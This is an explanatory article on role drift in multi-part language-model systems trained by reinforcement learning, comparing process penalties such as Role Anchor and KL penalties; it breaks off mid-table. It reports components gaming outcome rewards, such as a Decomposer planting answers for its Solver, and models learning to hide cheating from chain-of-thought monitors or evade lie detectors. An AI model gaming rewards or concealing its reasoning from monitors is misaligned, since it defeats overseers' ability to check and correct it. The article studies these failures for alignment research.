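# Whether penalising departures from assigned roles preserves accuracy in models trained by reinforcement learning

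## Systems with assigned parts, trained on the final answer

Many AI systems have several parts with different jobs. For example, one part searches a document collection and another answers from the results, or one part plans and another carries out the plan. Most of these parts are large language models, programs that produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each model gets its job from a prompt, which is a set of instructions placed before the input. A *component* is any part with its own job, whether a separate model, an agent (a model that acts in a loop, for instance by calling a search tool), or the *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. A component's *role* is the job the designer assigned to it.

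Developers often train such systems by reinforcement learning, in which a system attempts tasks, receives scores and shifts toward whatever scored well. The score usually depends only on the final answer. Training tends to raise *final accuracy*, the share of tasks on which the whole system's final answer is correct, but the components may stop doing their assigned jobs without affecting the score. Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker (2026), in *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?*, named this failure role drift and studied it in two question-answering systems.

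### Why designers split the work

A common reason for assigning separate parts is that facts change. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search component fetches passages and a model answers from them, so an operator can update the system by replacing the documents. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020) tested this with questions about world leaders ("Who is the President of Peru?") and two snapshots of Wikipedia. The system answered correctly for 70% of the 2016 leaders with the 2016 snapshot and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 snapshot. With the wrong year's snapshot, accuracy fell to 12% and 4% respectively. This drop suggests that the system relied on the documents, because a model that answered from memory would have given the same answers after the swap.

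In one of the systems that Cao and colleagues trained, the Reader is prompted to answer from the retrieved passages and to report when they do not support an answer. Suppose the question is "Are Mount Tamalpais and Mount Diablo in the same state?" The original passages place both mountains in California, so the answer is yes. If someone swaps in a passage that puts Mount Diablo in Nevada, a Reader that keeps to its role answers no, while one that falls back on memory still answers yes. Yes is true of the real mountains, but the edited passage stands in for a document such as a company handbook that changed last week, and the operator wants the answer to reflect the change.

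Speed and cost are another reason. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a product in which a lead agent running Claude Opus 4 splits a research query among subagents running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. Using three to five subagents at once, each making several tool calls in parallel, cut research time on complex queries by up to 90%. The cost advantage is limited, though, since the company's multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat. Splitting the query saves time and allows the use of smaller models, but only if the subagents do their assigned work.

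The other system in the role drift study is of this kind. A Decomposer with 7 billion parameters reads a complicated question and supporting passages, then writes a numbered list of simpler sub-questions. A Solver with 0.5 billion parameters answers them in order. In one example, the question was which other county borders the county containing Imperial. A Decomposer keeping to its role would ask which county Imperial is in, and then which other county borders "#1", a placeholder for the Solver's first answer. Instead, it took the name "Pecos County, Texas" from the passages and wrote it into the second and third sub-questions, so the Solver's first answer no longer mattered. The Solver still had to identify the bordering county, Crockett County.

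A planted name also makes the work harder to check, because the Decomposer has already found the name and left no record of that step. If the question keeps its placeholder, a reviewer can see the Solver arrive at Pecos County and verify that before moving on to the next step. Designers often want a chain of thought for the same reason, since it gives people something to inspect before they trust the answer.

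### How training on the final answer works

An *outcome reward* is a training score that depends only on whether the final answer is correct. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a well-known case, the reasoning model R1-Zero from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. DeepSeek used a rule to check each answer against the known solution, and gave equal weight to a format score for putting the reasoning between the right tags. Neither score depended on what the reasoning contained. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

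The method works by comparison. The model makes several attempts at the same question: 16 for DeepSeek's models, and in the role drift study eight for the retrieval system and four for the Decomposer's. Each attempt $i$ gets a reward $r_i$, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average:

$$A_i = r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)$$

The update then changes the model's parameters to make every token in an attempt more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to the size of $A_i$. *GRPO* (group relative policy optimization), the algorithm behind DeepSeek's models, also divides $A_i$ by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Zhang (2026) surveyed multi-agent papers in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* and found GRPO to be the default in most of them. Cao and colleagues used an older algorithm,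 REINFORCE, and also subtracted the group average.

Suppose that in one round a Decomposer writes four lists of sub-questions for the same question. Two of the lists include the answer, and they succeed because the weak Solver can copy a name more easily than it can find one.

| Attempt | Plants the answer? | Final answer | Reward | Reward minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | correct | 1 | +0.5 |
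| B | no | wrong | 0 | −0.5 |
| C | yes | correct | 1 | +0.5 |
| D | no | wrong | 0 | −0.5 |

The update makes A and C more likely, including their planted names. Nobody asked for planting and the reward has no term for it, but it occurred in the attempts that succeeded. B and D become less likely because the Solver failed, even though they may have been excellent decompositions. If all four attempts in a later round plant the answer and succeed, the average reward is 1, every difference from it is 0, and the update no longer favours any attempt. The reward then does nothing to bring the placeholder back.

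Training puts a similar pressure on the Reader. Its search component sometimes fetches a wrong passage, and on those questions memory is more likely to be right, so attempts that rely on memory score above average. In both systems, the training score is for the whole system and doesn't show which component was responsible. Zhang lists a related problem, in which one of several agents sharing a reward can contribute almost nothing and still receive equal credit.

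For a chain of thought the point has an exact form. Write $x$ for the question, $z$ for the reasoning text and $y$ for the correct answer. The expected outcome reward on that question is the probability of the correct answer, summed over every text the model might write on the way:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_z \pi(y \mid x, z)\,\pi(z \mid x)$$

The expected outcome reward depends only on the total probability of right answers, so a model can shift probability from readable reasoning to strange reasoning without losing reward, as long as the right answers still follow. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, proved that training on an outcome reward therefore sets no limit on how far the text can drift from human language. Training a model to imitate written examples does set a limit, because the examples stay fixed. One small model they trained on school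 arithmetic referred to the cost of grooming a dog as the cost of the dog.

### Role drift and the penalty against it

*Role drift* occurs when a component abandons its role during training while final accuracy holds or rises. Ordinary evaluations detect a component that gets worse at its job and lowers the system's accuracy, but they don't reveal role drift because accuracy doesn't fall. The component drifts by taking a *shortcut*, a way of earning the training score without doing the intended work.

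*Role fidelity* is how far a component's behaviour conforms to its role, as measured by a test made for that role. For the Reader, Cao and colleagues swap the evidence, as in the Mount Diablo example, and count how often the answer follows the new evidence. For the Decomposer, they measure the share of sub-questions that contain an answer the Solver was supposed to find. These scales are different, so a ten-point gain on one can't be compared with a ten-point gain on the other.

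Where the component is a chain of thought, the corresponding ideal is *faithful reasoning*, meaning written reasoning that matches what the model then does and on which its answer depends. *Faithful GRPO* (Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues, 2026) describes a mismatch in which a model looking at a picture reasons toward "lamp" and then answers "box", which is correct. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) tests dependence by cutting the reasoning off at successive points and measuring how much the model's prediction changes. If it hardly changes, the model had settled on its answer before it wrote the reasoning. The paper also tests whether a second model can recover an answer from the reasoning without seeing the question, since an answer can depend on text too vague for anyone else to follow.

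A *process penalty* is a term in the training objective that lowers the score when a component departs from its role or from a reference behaviour. In its simplest form the system maximises

$$\text{outcome reward} - \lambda \times \text{departure}$$

where the *penalty strength* λ sets how heavily the departure counts.

Suppose each planted attempt in the invented round above counts as a departure of 1. With λ = 0.5, A and C score 0.5 and B and D score 0, so planting still scores above average. Under GRPO, this penalty would make no difference in this round, because dividing by the standard deviation restores the original gap. With λ = 1.5, A and C score −0.5, and the update favours B and D, which kept to the role but got the answer wrong, so adherence to the role improves but final accuracy falls.

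Suppose B had succeeded without planting anything. With λ = 0.5, the four scores are 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 0, the average is 0.5, and B is the only attempt that the update makes more likely. How much accuracy a penalty sacrifices therefore depends heavily on whether the components ever succeed during training while keeping to their roles. A modest penalty can steer the system toward such attempts if they occur, but if they never do, a stronger penalty can only favour some failed attempts over others.

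### What a penalty can hold fixed

Any such term has to compare the component with something, and penalties differ in what they hold fixed.

The oldest choice is the model's overall behaviour. A *KL penalty* (after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) is a penalty on the difference between the trained model's token probabilities and those of a frozen reference model, usually a copy from before training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual estimate for a single token as

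$$\beta\,\big(\log \pi_{\text{trained}} - \log \pi_{\text{reference}}\big)$$

with β in the place of λ. If training has raised a token's probability from 20% to 60%, to invent a case, the penalty is β times the logarithm of 3, or about 1.1β. It is the same whether the token belongs to a planted county or to a better-worded sub-question.

That indifference is the main complaint against the KL penalty. Developers use the penalty to keep a model near the behaviour on which its reward was accurate, but *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) points out that it also limits how much the model can learn. The paper says the teams behind the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models dropped the penalty for tasks where a rule checks the answer. DeepSeek kept a weak form of it for R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1* gives a coefficient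 (β) of 0.001, and the team replaced the reference model with the latest version of the trained model every 400 steps.

Role Anchor, the method that Cao and colleagues propose, takes a narrower approach and penalises only changes in the effect of the role instruction. It runs the Reader on the same input twice, once with its role prompt and once with a neutral prompt that asks only for a concise answer. The effect is the gap between the two sets of token probabilities, and the penalty applies to changes in that gap from its value before reinforcement learning. The Reader can therefore improve at answering questions in general without incurring a penalty, but the penalty grows if the role prompt stops making a difference. A bad habit that develops equally under both prompts would also go unpenalised.

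The remaining choice is to base the penalty on a measured property of the output. R1-Zero had mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so DeepSeek trained the later R1 model with an added reward equal to the proportion of words in the target language. This has the same effect as penalising the proportion of other words. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the reward made the output more readable but slightly reduced performance. Kancheti and colleagues set minimum levels instead of a fixed penalty weight λ. One minimum applies to whether the answer follows from the reasoning, as judged by another language model, and others apply to whether the reasoning describes the image accurately. The weight on each requirement rises while the model falls short of it and drops once the model meets it.

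Measuring a property targets the fault directly, provided that the measure captures it. A penalty on sub-questions containing the words "Pecos County" would catch the Decomposer's list about Imperial, but it would miss a list containing "the county whose seat is Fort Stockton", which identifies the same place for the Solver.

Evaluating a process penalty requires finding out how it affects final accuracy and how the components behave under it. Sullivan and Koller proved that for any cap on a model's distance from human language, some looser cap allows a higher expected reward, but they did not establish how much higher. Their proof also counts a model as more distant when it merely becomes surer of the right answers, so it is of little use for estimating how much accuracy a particular system would lose, or for judging whether the lost accuracy came from work the designer wanted. A low penalty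 term shows that the components satisfied the measure, but they could have done so by returning to their roles or by finding another shortcut.

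## Four views on what holding the parts to their roles costs

Researchers disagree about what it means when accuracy falls under a process penalty, and some don't expect it to fall at all. They hold four views. The first is that the lost accuracy came from breaking the role, and the second is that sound process and accuracy support each other. The third is that pressure on the process teaches a model to hide its faults, and the fourth is that the designer may have been wrong to assign the role.

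### The lost accuracy came from breaking the role

When Cao and colleagues held the Decomposer to its role, the system lost, on average across three training runs, 86% of the accuracy that reinforcement learning had added. They call the loss "a diagnostic" and deny that it counts against their method. They say it measures how much of the improvement depended on the Decomposer passing answers to the Solver. The intended division of labour had never become much more accurate.

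The Reader's system lost far less accuracy, scoring 38.0% with the penalty and 44.7% without it. Cao and colleagues attribute the difference to the Reader still being able to improve at its own job, finding answers in passages. A Decomposer paired with a Solver one-fourteenth its size, they argue, has few ways to raise the score other than doing the Solver's work.

Cao and colleagues also argue that accuracy on the training questions understates the value of the Reader's role, because memory often does as well as the passages on those questions but fails once the facts change. They therefore call the choice of which source to trust "a deployment decision, not an epistemic fact", and present λ as a setting for each operator to choose. An operator whose documents change daily might accept a large loss of accuracy for a Reader that follows them, while one with a fixed encyclopedia might not.

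However, the diagnosis that the missing accuracy depended on breaking the role holds only if the penalty blocked nothing else. If the penalty also hindered honest decomposition, accuracy would fall in the same way, and the developer would wrongly dismiss the lost accuracy as not worth having.

### Sound process and accuracy support each other

Kancheti and colleagues give a reason to examine whether the training method is responsible for any loss of accuracy. They describe faithful reasoning and accurate answers as "complementary objectives", and their model, which had to meet minimum standards of reasoning, was two points more accurate than one trained without them. When they added similar measures as ordinary reward terms, accuracy fell. Their explanation is that when rewards are added together, a model can give up sound reasoning wherever a correct answer earns more reward. Minimum standards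 are meant to prevent this.

Penalising departures from assigned roles could plausibly preserve accuracy. A model that describes a picture correctly and answers from the description has more to work with than one that reasons toward "lamp" but answers "box", which gets nothing from its reasoning. Yu and colleagues added rewards for reasoning that affects the answer or suffices to recover it, and kept roughly the accuracy of outcome-only training. They note that such rewards shape how a model uses its reasoning but carry no information about the task, so they don't reliably raise accuracy where the model starts near zero.

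For the Decomposer, a better way of applying the pressure to stay in role could recover much of the lost accuracy only if honest decompositions sometimes succeed during training.

### Pressure on the process hides the fault

Both of these positions assume that someone can tell whether the component has gone back to its role. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025) that training on the process destroys that ability. He proposes that developers train a model only on its output, never on the method behind the output or the technique for inspecting that method. Developers rely on the inspection technique to find out when a model misbehaves, and a model trained against it learns to get past it. He quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2022 that optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts means "partially optimizing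 for unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect".

Mowshowitz accepts that the penalty may work at first. He was responding to an OpenAI experiment in which a monitor read a coding model's chain of thought and the training penalised signs of cheating. In his account, the model begins by cheating openly. A little pressure teaches it not to cheat, because that is the easiest way to avoid the penalty. Much more pressure teaches it to cheat again but leave the plan out of its reasoning, which is harder to learn but scores better. A developer who relied on the monitor would see no signs of cheating in either case.

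The rule also applies to indirect pressure. If developers close the task loopholes they spot by reading the reasoning, the cheating that remains will be the kind that doesn't show up there. OpenAI raised this possibility but had found no evidence of it.

Mowshowitz worries mainly about losing information, and he would use a good deal more computing to avoid it. He would rather have one reliable employee than three who might cheat whenever he isn't watching.

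Mowshowitz was writing about a single model's reasoning and internals, but people also inspect the Decomposer's sub-questions. Penalising planted names could leave reviewers with clues that are harder to spot, such as the county seat.

Some alignment researchers find Mowshowitz's rule too broad. Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of models, points out in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* that all training optimises some proxy for good behaviour. Developers accept this for a model's outputs but object to it for the chain of thought. Nanda sees no fundamental reason to allow training on behaviour but forbid it on internals, only open empirical questions.

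He expects training to find the easiest way to score well. A penalty therefore has to be very robust if defeating it is the only way to score well, but if there is also an intended way, the penalty only has to be harder to defeat than the intended way is to learn. By this reasoning, a penalty is safer on the Reader, which can improve by reading better, than on a Decomposer whose Solver fails at honest sub-questions.

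The forum post *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (CoT stands for chain of thought) argues at greater length for training on accurate and varied measures. It cites an experiment by the research group FAR, which labelled training data using a lie detector that reads a model's internal activity. When the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, models learned to evade it and lied more than 85% of the time. When it caught more than about 80%, they lied less than 25% of the time. The post also reports Josh Levy's objection to the OpenAI experiment, which is that the monitor had access to the model's reasoning but not its actions, so the model could escape the penalty just by hiding its plan. If the monitor had also had access to the code edits, solving the problem honestly might have been easier than hiding the cheating in both places.

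Critics of the post mostly ask what would be left for testing. In a comment quoted in the post, Bronson Schoen argues that a developer who trains on behaviour can still check the chain of thought and the internals, but one who trains on the internals and stops seeing bad behaviour may only have hidden it. The post's author agrees that keeping some measures out of training is good, but doubts that they are indispensable. The author argues that parents don't often avoid teaching a child to behave well just to have something left to test, though he or she concedes that the analogy is imperfect.

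A calculation by Matt MacDermott, summarised in the post, suggests that a measure can be far more useful outside training than in it. Suppose that 10% of training methods produce an aligned model, and that a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. A developer tries different methods and discards every model that fails. Of all the models, 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% are aligned and pass, and 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% are misaligned and pass, so half of the models that pass are aligned. If the developer instead adds the test to the training score, and the test is easy to get around, nearly every model passes and the aligned share stays at about 10%.

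Cao and colleagues did keep a measure out of the training score, the evidence swap that tests the Reader. A pass on the swap would mean less if they had rewarded the Reader for it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher whom the post quotes, objects to combining process rewards with outcome rewards, as "outcome reward minus λ times departure" does. He considers each acceptable alone. Process rewards are fairly safe, though he expects them to produce weaker models, and the cheating that outcome rewards cause stays visible in the chain of thought. When the two are combined, the outcome reward favours cheating and the process reward favours concealing it.

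### The role may be the designer's mistake

All of these arguments rest on the assumption that the role is worth keeping. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) gives the best-known reason to doubt it. Over 70 years of AI research, Sutton argues, researchers repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their systems, then lost to general methods that used more computation. In chess, programs based on human understanding of the game lost to the massive search that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The same happened in Go some 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that relied on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. The built-in knowledge always helped at first, which made it hard to give up, but progress later levelled off.

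Sutton advises building in only the methods for discovering structure. Dividing the work between a Decomposer and a Solver instead builds in a designer's guess about how to answer hard questions. If training moves work from the small model to the large one, it may have corrected a poor allocation, in which case a penalty that moves the work back would restore the mistake.

Much engineering practice already fits this view, whether or not the engineers agree with it. Cao and colleagues list optimisers such as DSPy, TextGrad and AFlow, which tune a whole pipeline against a score for its final output and don't check whether each part still does its original job. DeepSeek's R1-Zero also supports Sutton's view, since its accuracy on a mathematics competition rose fivefold under a reward that didn't depend on the content of its reasoning.

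But the history Sutton describes is about performance. Chess programs and speech recognisers had an agreed score, and the methods that scored best won. An operator may want answers that come from this week's handbook. The training questions don't measure whether they do, and more computation won't teach a model to use the handbook if nothing in training depends on it. Sutton's argument is strongest against roles that exist only to raise accuracy. If a designer split up the questions only because splitting seemed likely to raise accuracy, and planting answers raises it more, there is little reason left to enforce the split.

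### Why a penalty cannot raise the best attainable reward

A short proof settles one part of the dispute. Let $\theta$ be a complete setting of a system's parameters, $R(\theta)$ its expected outcome reward and $L(\theta)$ the size of its departure from the role. Suppose that $\theta_0$ maximises $R$ and that $\theta_\lambda$ maximises $R - \lambda L$ over the same possible settings. Then

$$R(\theta_\lambda) \le R(\theta_0)$$

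because no setting has a higher $R$ than $\theta_0$. The two can be equal, for example if one of the settings with the highest reward also has the smallest departure.

Strengthening the penalty can't raise the reward either. Take two strengths $a < b$, and write $R_a$ and $L_a$ for the reward and departure at the best setting under $a$, and $R_b$ and $L_b$ for those under $b$. Each setting is at least as good as the other under its own penalty, so

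$$R_a - aL_a \ge R_b - aL_b$$

$$R_b - bL_b \ge R_a - bL_a$$

Adding the two lines cancels the rewards and leaves $(b-a)(L_a - L_b) \ge 0$. Since $b$ is larger than $a$, $L_a \ge L_b$, so the departure can't grow as the penalty gets stronger. The first line rearranges to $R_a - R_b \ge a(L_a - L_b)$. The right-hand side is zero or more, so $R_a \ge R_b$.

The second line also limits the loss in reward, $R_a - R_b \le b(L_a - L_b)$. Compared with no penalty, a penalty of weight λ makes a perfectly trained system lose at most λ times the reduction in departure. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the departure is the share of sub-questions with planted answers, λ is 0.2, and the share falls from 60% to 10%. The system then loses at most 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 of reward, or ten points of accuracy.

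The same logic applies to minimum standards like those of Kancheti and colleagues, because the best setting that meets a standard can't outperform the best setting overall. The proof also implies that in a perfectly trained system, the departure term never rises as λ rises, whatever the term measures, so a fall in it doesn't show that the component has returned to its role.

If accuracy rises under a penalty, either training fell short of the optimum, the test differs from the training reward, or the gain is noise. An older robotics result shows how much the first explanation can matter. In *SPIRE*, Zhou, Garg and colleagues (2024) trained simulated robot arms on tasks with several stages. A planner handled the easy movements and handed the delicate ones to a learned policy. The policy first imitated 200 human demonstrations per task, then trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward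 of 1 for completing a stage and 0 otherwise. A KL penalty kept it close to the policy learned by imitation. They then removed the penalty on two tasks and compared average success over five training runs.

| Task | Success with KL penalty | Success without |
|---|---|---|
| Three Piece | 84.0% | 17.6% |
| Tool Hang | 74.4% | 0% |

The policies trained without the penalty also started from imitation, but they drifted away from it immediately and never returned, because successes were too rare to correct the drift.

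Training without the penalty could still find a good policy. Zhou and colleagues report a standard deviation of 39.4 points for the five unpenalised runs on Three Piece. With an average of 17.6%, that is possible only if one run succeeded 88% of the time and the other four never did. The successful run did slightly better than the average run with the penalty. The penalty helped by keeping the search where it could reach rewards. A language model that already answers a fair share of its questions correctly gets more guidance from its reward, so a penalty helps it less.

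The Decomposer's results may also reflect unfinished training. As Cao and colleagues raised the penalty strength λ, accuracy fell at middling values and then partly recovered, to 35%, at λ = 1, which can't happen in a perfectly trained system. They suggest that the strongest penalty forced the Decomposer to find a legitimate strategy that it never fully adopted under weaker penalties.

On a different test, in which the evidence was swapped, the Reader trained with Role Anchor was right 87% of the time, compared with 59% for the Reader trained without it. The penalty helped this much because the outcome reward never covered such cases.

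In the same team's comparison of penalty strengths, the weakest penalty raised the Reader system's ordinary accuracy from 34% to 41%. The team suggests that mild enforcement helps when memory is less reliable than the passages. But noise is harder to rule out here, because the unpenalised system scored 44.7% in the team's main comparison. Its two scores differ by 10.7 points, which is more than the apparent gain of 7 points.

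### Where the views part

The proof uses the developer's definitions of reward and departure, so it can't show whether the lost accuracy was worth having. Someone who only wants the name of the right county is worse off when the Decomposer stops planting it. Cao and colleagues reply that accuracy gained this way is fragile and may not carry over to a new Solver or to unfamiliar questions. A developer could check by replacing the Solver and measuring how much of the gain remains.

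Mowshowitz and those who would train on the process disagree mainly about whether the penalty measures how well a component keeps to its role. Settling this takes a test that had no influence on training and that differs enough from the penalty that a component which learned to satisfy the penalty couldn't pass the test by the same trick.

A penalty could measure departures from a role perfectly and still enforce the wrong role. Sutton would expect a designer's division of labour to limit a system's performance eventually. That is a good reason to drop a role that was only a means to accuracy, but a weak reason if the operator needs to update the documents or audit the steps.

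A developer who accepts the role and trusts the measure may still doubt that a penalty is the right tool. MacDermott's arithmetic supports using the measure to reject finished models instead. Another option is to remove the opportunity to depart from the role, for instance by withholding the passages from the Decomposer so that it can't copy answers from them.

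## Role Anchor: measuring a role and penalising its loss

Cao and colleagues propose Role Anchor, a process penalty based on a measure of how much a role prompt changes a component's predictions.

### Role utility

Let $h$ stand for the input and whatever the component has written so far, $v$ for a possible next token, $s_r$ for the role prompt and $s_0$ for the neutral prompt. Cao and colleagues define the *role utility* of $v$ as

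$$u(h,v) = \log p(v \mid h, s_r) - \log p(v \mid h, s_0)$$

If the role prompt doubles a token's probability, the token's utility is log 2, or about 0.69. If it halves the probability, the utility is −0.69, and if it makes no difference, the utility is zero.

The name comes from economics, where a utility describes what someone's choices favour. Cao and colleagues show that the role-prompted predictions are the distribution $q$ that maximises

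$$\mathbb{E}_{v \sim q}[u(h,v)] - \text{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid h, s_0)\big)$$

The component behaves as if it were favouring high-utility tokens, with a penalty for moving away from its neutral behaviour. Any two sets of predictions that give every token some probability can be described this way, so the description adds no claim about what happens inside the model. But it does show that the same utility leads to different behaviour if the neutral behaviour changes.

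Developers already use this kind of log-ratio to strengthen prompts in finished models. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) describes classifier-free guidance, which multiplies the difference between predictions with and without a prompt by a number γ, then adds the result to the predictions without the prompt. Setting γ to 1 gives the ordinary prompted predictions, and a larger γ strengthens the prompt's effect. Role Anchor is instead meant to keep the difference the same during training.

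### Why the utilities need centring

Raw utilities can change even when the role prompt has the same effect as before. In a hypothetical example, a Reader chooses between the answer in the passage and one other answer. Before training, it is equally likely to give either answer under the neutral prompt, and the role prompt triples the odds of the passage's answer. Training then makes it better at finding answers in passages under either prompt.

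| | Neutral prompt | Role prompt | Utility | Centred utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before: passage's answer | 50% | 75% | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Before: other answer | 50% | 25% | −0.69 | −0.55 |
| After: passage's answer | 80% | 92.3% | 0.14 | 0.55 |
| After: other answer | 20% | 7.7% | −0.96 | −0.55 |

The role prompt still triples the odds, from 4:1 to 12:1, yet both utilities have fallen by 0.26 because probabilities must sum to 1, which leaves less room to raise the probability of an answer already at 80%. A penalty on the squared change in raw utility would be 0.07, even though the Reader has only become better at its job.

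Cao and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the average utility from each token's utility:

$$\bar u(h,v) = u(h,v) - \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{v' \in C} u(h,v')$$

Here $C$ is a set of tokens. In the experiments, it contains the five tokens to which the current model assigns the highest probability at that point in the text. Centring removes any shift common to all the tokens in $C$, so only the role prompt's effect on their relative probabilities remains.

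### From utilities to a penalty

The penalty compares the trained model with a frozen reference from before reinforcement learning. The Decomposer's reference is the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model, and the Reader's is Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct after three passes of supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers).

At each position in the text, Cao and colleagues compute the centred utilities of the same five tokens in both models. They square the differences and average them over tokens and positions:

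$$L_{\text{role}} = \text{average of } \big(\bar u_{\text{trained}}(h,v) - \bar u_{\text{reference}}(h,v)\big)^2$$

The system then maximises the outcome reward minus $\lambda L_{\text{role}}$. In the main experiments, λ was 0.05 for the Reader's system and 1 for the Decomposer's. The loss starts at zero because the two models are identical at the start.

If the invented Reader instead ended up with an 80% chance of giving the passage's answer under both prompts, its centred utilities would go from ±0.55 to zero. The loss would be 0.55², or about 0.30.

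### What the prompts ask for

The utility depends as much on the neutral prompt as on the role prompt, because anything the two have in common cancels out. Both of the Decomposer's prompts include instructions for writing two to four sub-questions and for referring to an earlier answer by its number. The role prompt adds a worked example about Mount Everest and the instruction "do not write the answer entity from the passages; use #N instead".

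Role Anchor therefore mainly protects the effect that the ban and its example have on the Decomposer. If training made the model worse at splitting up questions under both prompts, the penalty might not rise, even though splitting up questions is most of what a designer would call the role.

The Reader's prompts differ more. Only the role prompt mentions the passages, and it also tells the Reader not to "rely on outside knowledge that conflicts with the passages".

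Cao and colleagues checked whether role prompts affected the original models before training, because a prompt with no effect would leave nothing to preserve.

| Measure | Role prompt | Neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Reader follows swapped evidence | 65.9% | 58.0% |
| Reader answers correctly from an unrelated passage | 20.5% | 27.2% |
| Sub-questions with a planted answer | 13.0% | 21.0% |

A low score is better on the last two measures. Answering correctly from an unrelated passage suggests that the Reader is using its memory.

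The role prompt improves all three measures by only seven or eight percentage points. Under the neutral prompt, the Reader already follows swapped evidence more than half the time, and 79% of the Decomposer's sub-questions contain no planted answers. So most of the good behaviour at the start doesn't depend on the role prompt, and the penalty protects only the part that does.

For the Reader, the check was also done on a slightly different model from the penalty's reference model, because fine-tuning came in between.

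### What a zero penalty allows

Cao and colleagues' Proposition 1 gives the exact condition for a loss of zero. It holds if and only if, in every context, the trained model's utilities equal the reference's plus a constant:

$$u_{\text{trained}}(h,v) = u_{\text{reference}}(h,v) + c(h)$$

The constant $c(h)$ can vary with the context but not with the token. If the centred utilities match, the raw utilities can differ only by the difference between their averages, which is the same for every token. Conversely, if the raw utilities differ by a constant, their averages differ by the same constant, so centring removes it.

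The condition can also be written in terms of the trained model's behaviour:

$$p_{\text{trained}}(v \mid h, s_r) \propto p_{\text{trained}}(v \mid h, s_0)\, e^{u_{\text{reference}}(h,v)}$$

The penalty allows any neutral behaviour, provided that the role prompt still reweights it as it did originally. If the neutral behaviour deteriorates, the behaviour under the role prompt can therefore deteriorate too.

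A simplified Decomposer with only two options, planting the answer or writing an abstract sub-question, shows how large the effect could be. Before training it plants 13% of the time under the role prompt and 21% under the neutral one. The gap in log-odds is

$$\log\frac{0.13}{0.87} - \log\frac{0.21}{0.79} = -0.576$$

so the role prompt multiplies the odds of planting by $e^{-0.576}$, or 0.56.

Suppose training raises the planting rate under the neutral prompt to 60%, or odds of 1.5. If the role prompt still multiplies the odds by 0.56, the odds under the role prompt are 0.84, a planting rate of 46%. The penalty is zero even though the rate under the role prompt has more than tripled.

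Centring makes this possible. Both raw utilities have risen by 0.21, just as both of the invented Reader's utilities fell by 0.26 when it improved. An uncentred penalty would be above zero in either case. With only two options, it would be zero only at the original rates of 13% and 21%. The centred formula doesn't distinguish a component that has learned its task from one that has learned to plant answers under both prompts.

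The calculation treats rates measured on whole sub-questions as single-token probabilities, and it only illustrates what the formula allows. Cao and colleagues found that planting stayed close to its starting rate under Role Anchor, so their Decomposer didn't take this route. They don't report how the trained Decomposer behaved under the neutral prompt, so their results don't show why it didn't.

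### Whether behaviour spreads from one prompt to another

One possible explanation is that planting didn't spread easily from the role prompt to the neutral one. The system is scored on what the Decomposer writes under its role prompt, so the reward directly favours planting under that prompt. The reward affects behaviour under the neutral prompt only because the model uses the same parameters for both.

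In the two-option example, increasing the probability of planting from 13% to 46% raises its log-odds by 1.73. If none of that rise spreads to the neutral prompt, the penalty (before multiplying by λ) is 0.75. If half spreads, the penalty is 0.19, and if all of it spreads, the penalty is zero.

Sometimes nearly all of a change trained under one prompt does carry over to another. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter model to complete computer tasks without using more access than each task needed. They trained it under a long prompt with reminders to limit its access, then tested it under both that prompt and a one-line prompt. The table gives the share of attempts that completed the task safely.

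| | Long prompt | One-line prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.65% | 57.95% |
| After training | 97.63% | 97.39% |

The log-odds of safe completion rose by more than 3 under both prompts, while the gap between the prompts changed by only about 0.05. If the long prompt were the role prompt and the one-line prompt the neutral one, the two-option formula would give a penalty below 0.001. The new behaviour was desirable here, but the formula would give an undesirable one the same penalty.

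*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports the opposite pattern. Its experiments included fine-tuning models on insecure code under the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Training on insecure code can make a model misbehave more generally. These models rarely misbehaved without such a prompt, but a prompt as short as "You are evil" readily brought the misbehaviour back.

In both studies, the prompt encouraged the behaviour that the models learned, whereas the Decomposer's role prompt forbids planting, so neither study settles how far planting would spread. Cao and colleagues could find out by running the trained Decomposer under its neutral prompt and counting the planted answers.

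### How it differs from a KL penalty

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual form of the KL penalty, in which the trained model and the reference receive the same input. For a component with a role, that input includes the role prompt, so the penalty depends on how far the component's behaviour under that prompt has moved from the reference's. It uses no neutral prompt. The simplified Decomposer shows the difference. The last two columns use different scales and leave out the weights λ and β, so values can be compared only within a column.

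| Result of training | Planting, neutral prompt | Planting, role prompt | Role Anchor loss | KL divergence |
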